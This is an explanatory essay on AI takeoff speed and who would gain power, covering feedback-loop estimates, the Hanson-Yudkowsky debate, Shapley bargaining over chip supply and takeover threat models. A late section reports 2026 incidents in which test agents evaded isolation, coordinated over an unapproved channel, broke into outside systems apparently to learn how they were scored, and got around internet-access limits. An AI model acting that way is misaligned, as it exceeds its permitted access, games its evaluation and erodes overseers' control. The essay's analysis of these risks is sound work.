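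### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of how strongly AI currently feeds back into AI research. It has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. In the long run, then, it takes about three times the effort to triple efficiency.
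2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 7 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort again. This requires each point to make research about 15% more productive.

The third step is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Tripling algorithmic efficiency would then multiply research effort by about 1.9, less than the threefold increase needed for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, but they also think the gain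 per point has been increasing.

At 9% per point, the feedback loop's strength is about 0.56, below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion. An initial gain of 1 would lead to further gains of 0.56, 0.31, 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the initial gain. So AI could more than double the long-run effect of hiring more researchers without causing an explosion.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the first step. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still only triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But technical workers in one survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point, below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster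 than this calculation assumes, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher.

Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, since plausible figures give opposite answers.

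### More code than software

Software development is a more direct test of how much gains in one task carry over to the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code increased the number of saved changes to code ("commits") by 40%. The total increase was 140% with coding agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

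But releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces increased moderately, and total app use didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is only 0.25. We would expect this from the ring of tools shortly after a single link becomes stronger, with huge growth in the next tool and much less in those further along.

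Counts of code are therefore a poor measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the pattern on GitHub applies there, progress rose by much less. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at deciding how to continue a research project. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is better evidence on the bottleneck because choosing what to do next is a task people still do, but it doesn't measure whether those choices lead to discoveries.

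AI agents may also make quick progress at first by finding the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to orchard robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a piece of software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, an agent can at most double the software's speed. If training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total cost falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until a part that AI can't improve holds it back.

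They also distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, useful in the rest of the economy. An AI system can get quick feedback on whether a program runs faster, but not on whether a hospital is better organised. So AI could get better at mathematics and programming at an accelerating rate while most of the economy hardly changed. If that happened, Good would be right about AI research and Vinding about the world economy, at least until progress in narrow capabilities spread to broad ones.

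### Vinding's forecasts so far

In an appendix he added to his post in 2023 and last updated in September 2024, Vinding also predicted that the relative growth in the capabilities of large AI models would slow within the next few years. He gave three reasons. If spending on the largest models kept growing at its average rate since 2012, it would exceed the entire output of the United States soon after 2026. Memory and the connections between chips were improving much more slowly than the models were growing. Companies were also likely to run out of high-quality text for training before 2026.

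Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows no such slowdown. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In its data up to September 2026, the best score has grown about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the faster rate.

This counts against Vinding's forecast, though not decisively. "The next few years" aren't quite over, and relative growth depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues treat each extra point as multiplying capability by the same amount, so 15 points a year is a constant rate of relative growth. If the score itself is the measure of capability, the same 15 points are a smaller percentage each year. But on any reasonable scale, the limits Vinding listed haven't yet stopped AI from improving rapidly. Companies may have found ways around some of them,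 for example by spending more on data for training models after they have learned from ordinary text.

The index doesn't show that AI is causing its own acceleration either. Progress sped up in the spring of 2024, nearly a year before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and it hasn't clearly sped up again since such agents became common. AI's help may only have offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Larger budgets and new training methods could also explain the faster pace.

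Vinding's economic expectations have done better. He gave less than a 10% chance that either American or world output would more than double by 2027, and neither is close to doubling. World output grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

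However, many supporters of the single-bottleneck model would also expect ordinary growth at this stage, since they predict an explosion only after AI surpasses people in enough of the right abilities. Vinding's view would have much stronger evidence behind it if AI came to do nearly all research and planning and the world economy still grew by 3% a year.

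## What mutual dependence implies for who gains capability

How fast AI capability grows and who ends up with it are separate questions. The world economy could keep growing by 3% a year while one company gains control of most of it, and explosive growth could leave power about as widely spread as it is now. A takeoff is "local" if rapid growth happens inside one system or project, and "distributed" if it happens across many that depend on one another. Mutual dependence seems to favour a distributed takeoff, because a party that needs all the others' products can't easily grow much faster than they do, but that depends on how hard each party is to replace.

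### A company that improves its own tools

Robin Hanson argued for a distributed takeoff in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for AI that improves itself very quickly.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan could work.

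Like Vinding, Hanson thinks that cycles of tools improving tools drive growth. But he says these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy. The closest thing to UberTool that he knows of was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that effective tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

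Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because what his team produced did too little to help it produce more. A mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, whereas an AI that was better at AI research could do the next round of research itself. Yudkowsky also wrote that a takeoff lasting two years instead of a week would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard-of.

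Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One is interdependence, because when firms buy inputs from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Another is how easily information leaks, because leaks let competitors copy the best design. He thinks leaks are the main reason farming and industry left more survivors than the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all the others.

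Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble copying one another. He argued that if two of them independently learned what an apple is, each would store the knowledge in a form the other couldn't use, so improvements would stay inside the system that made them. This part of his case has held up poorly, because most large language models now share a basic design, they can exchange ideas in English or code, and some developers publish weights that anyone can retrain. But Yudkowsky allowed an exception for systems that the same programmers had built in the same way, and thousands of copies of one company's model fit that description. Knowledge can spread quickly among those copies without leaving the company.

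Hanson called the belief that one group could do without everyone else a dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead. Yudkowsky offered the personal computer as a counterexample. Sending information costs very little, yet computers did most hard calculations on their own processors instead of sending them to distant specialists. Since then, people have moved much of their hardest computing to data centres full of specialised chips, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

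Neither of them described the AI industry of 2026 very well. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces a later passage in which Hanson describes the typical local scenario as a small team with tiny resources finding a big innovation in AI software. Yudkowsky liked to call this "a brain in a box in a basement". But the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Few companies can build on this scale.

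### Many services and many AIs

Eric Drexler proposed another kind of distributed takeoff in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues for picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" that perform tasks for people, rather than as a single mind with goals of its own. One service might translate, another might diagnose diseases, and others would do the research that produces better services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that this research could itself become automatic, so there could be an intelligence explosion before anyone had built a single general agent.

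EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's view that agents are one class of product, not "a natural or necessary engine of progress". If he is right, people could get the benefits of very capable AI without giving any one system broad goals. That would remove one route to takeover, but a single company could still run the translation, medical and research services on its own computers and decide who may use them. People may also still want agents, because telling one agent to make money is less work than coordinating a hundred services.

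The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that any one AI would do best by trading. As Sotala explains, an AI that works on improving itself competes with a whole economy that is improving the same technologies. It would gain more by working on whatever it does best and buying the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or 10 machine parts in a day, and a person can produce one design or one part. If the AI makes a part itself, it gives up 100 designs. If it buys the part from the person for 50 designs, it saves 50, and the person gets 50 designs instead of the one they could have made.

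This shows that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't determine how many designs people would get for each part, which could be anywhere between one and 100. It also doesn't guarantee that the trade will last. If better robots let the AI make 1,000 parts a day, it gives up only one design for each part it makes, and it no longer has a reason to buy parts from people. Yudkowsky also noted that training and supervising a worker and checking the results can cost more than the work is worth. He compared people in an economy of fast AIs to a country where nobody can invest.

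Hall himself expected AIs to end up trading mostly with each other. Sotala writes that a mind thinking a thousand times as fast as a person might wait what feels like an hour for another such mind to finish a mental task, but what feels like a month and a half for a person to do it. Hall imagined a community of AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. No single AI takes over in this scenario, but people still lose control. Sotala notes that the AIs might at first order manufactured goods from people, which would give people some time because factories are slow. A distributed takeoff therefore protects people only as long as other participants still depend on them.

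Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that to be a very long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power and argue, much like Vinding, that people owe their power to their tools and not to raw intelligence. On this view, a very capable AI system has only as much power as people give it. People can limit that power by ordinary means, such as monitoring the system, building in ways to stop it, and giving it only the access its task requires, a rule that security engineers call "least privilege".

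The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That is a fair objection to the label "normal technology", but the argument about power has a different weakness. Even if power comes entirely from tools, a system might get hold of tools that nobody gave it.

### What the scarcest supplier can ask for

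Dependence can also concentrate power with whoever is hardest to replace. Suppose three AI developers all need chips from a single supplier. The supplier and any one developer can together produce a surplus of 100, and adding more developers doesn't increase it. The developers can't produce any surplus without the supplier, and the supplier can't produce any without at least one developer, so the dependence is mutual.

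The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a surplus. The parties arrive one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the value its arrival adds. A party's share is its average credit over all possible orders. The supplier completes a working pair unless it arrives first, which happens a quarter of the time, so its share is 75. A developer gets credit only if the supplier arrives first and that developer second. This has a 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 chance of happening, so each developer's share is about 8.3.

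The table applies the same method to some other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Each supplier | Each developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supplier, three developers | 75 | 8.3 |
| One supplier, one developer | 50 | 50 |
| Two interchangeable suppliers, three developers | 30 | 13.3 |
| Three suppliers who are all essential, three developers | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| One supplier, three developers, one of whom can make its own chips | 25 | 58.3 for the one with its own chips, 8.3 for each of the others |

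The developers do the cleverest work, but the supplier gets most of the money. This supports Vinding's view that rewards don't automatically go to the greatest cognitive ability. It also counts against the hope that dependence spreads power. In the last row, one developer no longer needs the supplier, and its share rises sevenfold while the supplier's falls by two thirds.

Shapley's method averages over every order of arrival, but real bargaining can be harsher on the developers. If they bid against one another, each can offer to accept a little less than its rivals, until the supplier gets nearly everything. The developers can expect 50 between them, instead of 25, if they bargain as a group.

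The real chip industry looks more like a chain of suppliers than a single supplier. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and Fortune reported that it earned $89 billion from data centres in the three months to July 2026. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures those chips, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only producer of the equipment that prints the finest circuits. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which weakens Nvidia's position but not ASML's. Data centres also need electricity and grid connections, which different companies supply in different places.

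Governments have power over the chain too. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data centres in China, where American export rules and Chinese policy restrict its sales. The division in the table assumes that everyone keeps agreements and nobody uses force, but states can break agreements and use force. In a passage Hanson quotes, Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the 2008 debate, doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a company with a decisive lead in private hands.

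A large share of the surplus also doesn't by itself give anyone control over what AI systems do. A chip supplier can become very rich without any say in how developers train their models. To get a say, it would have to make deliveries conditional on training choices, and the developers, other customers and governments might all resist.

### How many companies a feedback loop needs

Whether suppliers can hold a developer back also depends on what kind of improvement drives the takeoff. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops in which AI helps improve something that then produces more or better AI.

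| Loop | What AI improves | Who has to take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | One developer that already has enough chips and power |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Developers, chip designers, manufacturers and the makers of their equipment |
| Chip production | The number of chips | All of these, and also mines, builders, power companies and the governments that give permission |

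The software loop is the closest to Yudkowsky's local takeoff, because a company could run it with the resources it already has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates a roughly even chance that the loop would produce accelerating progress once AI can do the research. This estimate is not very firm, because the evidence is mixed on whether more thinking can replace more computing.

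Forethought's two scenarios for the coming decade show how much the software loop could reduce a developer's dependence on its suppliers. In both, the computing power for training models and the computing power for running them each grow 2.5-fold a year, nearly all from hardware that developers have to buy or rent. Algorithms become twice as efficient each year without the software loop and eight times as efficient with it. Multiplying the three factors gives yearly growth in AI research effort of about 12-fold and 50-fold. Measured in doublings, algorithms contribute about a quarter of the growth in the first scenario and just over half in the second, so even with the software loop, nearly half of a developer's progress would still depend on suppliers.

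A software lead could also improve a developer's position in the other two loops. If the developer got so far ahead that no other company could make good use of new chips, the chip supplier would effectively have only one customer. In the Shapley example, the supplier's share would fall from 75 to 50, and the developer's would rise from 8.3 to 50.

Of the three loops, chip production seems the safest from takeover by one of its participants because it has so many, but it might become less safe later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that people will build the first capable robots, and that growth will be fairly gradual until robots can mine materials, assemble parts and build more factories. After that, one owner might be able to run operations that now take thousands of companies. Whether that happened would depend on who owned the robots, the land and the mines, and on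 whether laws against monopolies still worked.

### More technology within reach

Gloor bases his case for a quick takeover both on tools amplifying differences in ability and on more of the world's tools becoming accessible by computer, unless people protect them. He mentions a *Die Hard* film in which someone uses a computer to take control of a city's street lights, which is possible only if the city has already computerised them.

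Gloor's argument gets stronger if the number of connected systems grows faster than their protection improves. If a society has 1,000 connected systems and one in 100 is badly protected, an intruder can get into 10 of them. If it later has 100,000 systems and only one in 1,000 is badly protected, an intruder can get into 100.

Vinding's first of three reasons for doubting Gloor's conclusion is that an AI system's rivals would also be more capable. This has been true of the leading developers so far. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 late that month. A model that tried to seize power would face defenders with models nearly as good. However, public scores don't cover models still in development, and capable rivals help only if they notice the attempt and resist it. Copies of the same model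 might also join the attempt, whichever company was using them.

Vinding's second reason is that a more advanced society has more technology for an AI to master before it could take over. This is less persuasive for tools that are easy to use. Someone can send a payment without understanding banking software, and an AI model can use an online service by reading its instructions. But running a chip factory without people's help would take far more knowledge, much of it practical. So the complexity of modern technology probably does more to delay an AI's independence than to prevent it from gaining influence.

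His third reason is that society will know more about the risks and limits of AI, and how to counter them. Some of that knowledge came from accidents in 2026, when AI agents got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach.

### When AI agents used other people's systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

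Baumann suggested that an AI might coerce people into doing what it couldn't do itself. The agents of 2026 used other people's computers without having to coerce or trade with anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit a system's access is sensible, but these cases show that developers can fail to follow it even when they intend to.

The agents also looked a little like Hall's community of AIs, which share ideas faster than people can supervise them. But the agents all belonged to one developer and ran on computers it could switch off, so the episode was local as well as distributed.

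Suppliers' power to cut off an AI system's electricity or chips is much less useful if they find out late that they have a reason to use it. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. For about a week, the company with the most direct control over the agents didn't know it had a reason to use that control.

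None of this was close to a takeover. As far as the published accounts show, the agents didn't gain lasting control of anything important, and breaking into a computer is very different from running an economy. They were also being tested on hacking, so their behaviour isn't a good guide to how often agents doing ordinary office work would try the same thing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the tendency can increase from one model to the next. TNW reported that Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

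Society did learn from these events, as Vinding predicted. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it tightened its controls. But knowing about a risk evidently doesn't make it easy to prevent. In September another of OpenAI's agents got around limits on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and the company paused more of its work.

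### How long a lead lasts

If everyone could quickly copy the best AI models, one developer's lead would matter less. The closest available measure of this is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months on its Capabilities Index. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the leading open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account, well below Claude Opus 5.5's 58. That gap can't be converted directly into months.

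A constant lag in time can become a much larger gap in capability if progress speeds up. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every four months. A developer three months ahead is about 1.7 times as capable as its followers. If capability doubled every two weeks, the same three months would make the leader about 90 times as capable. So the short lags of recent years are reassuring about the present, but they don't show that followers would stay close during an intelligence explosion.

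Followers also need computers. A small company that downloads a model's weights has the same model as a large one, but not the data centres to run a million copies. In the software loop, the weights help a company start research, but how much it can do still depends on its chips. Open weights therefore spread the ability to use AI more widely than the ability to improve it.

Developers can also withhold some of their models' capabilities from the public. Axios reported that when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the company said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This gives the testers time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. It also lets one company decide who can defend themselves with the best tools, and for how long.

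Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on such restrictions in general. They prefer resilience, which Batabyal, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes as decentralisation, transparency, stronger defences and the ability to adapt. They argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and concentrates power. The argument is convincing for most uses of AI. For cyberattacks, it depends on whether defenders can repair their systems as fast as attackers can exploit them, and a hospital with old software may take years to catch up. A restriction that gives defenders access first could also increase resilience, provided it really is temporary and the first group includes more than organisations close to the developer.

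### Where to direct the effort

Yudkowsky's advice follows from his view of what he called the tech landscape. If progress is smooth, no developer can take everything, even if none of them share what they find. If it is somewhat steep, a leader can pull away unless developers share. If it has cliffs, one more discovery could give a developer the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared their earlier findings. He put AI in the last category. Someone who agrees with him should work mainly on individual AI systems, to make sure that the first AI able to improve itself has safe goals and that nobody steals it or lets it escape.

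Hanson worried that this way of thinking could bring about the conflict it describes. Developers who believe that the winner will take everything have a reason to hide their work and refuse to cooperate. He would rather see companies seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another because they expect others to do the same. Property law, contracts and rules against monopolies protect this dependence, which makes them very important. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI system that can take over has little reason to respect them.

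If power goes to those who are hard to replace, people who want to reduce the risk of takeover should also pay attention to the owners of chips, factories and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. It treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. It also argues for acting early, because agreements to share power are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win.

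These aims can conflict. A sole chip supplier can stop a dangerous project by refusing to supply it, but could also use its position to enrich itself or favour one government. A second supplier would reduce that power (in the Shapley example, each supplier's share would drop to 30), but a dangerous project could then continue unless both refused. Someone who mainly fears a rogue AI may therefore prefer a few well-guarded chokepoints, while someone who mainly fears a dictator will want more suppliers in more countries.

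Some measures are useful either way. If a data-centre operator can detect when agents exceed their permitted access and stop them within minutes, it is harder for an AI system to use stolen computing power, and the owner's threat of refusal becomes credible. But the operator would need outside supervision, because it could use the same controls to shut out competitors or political opponents.
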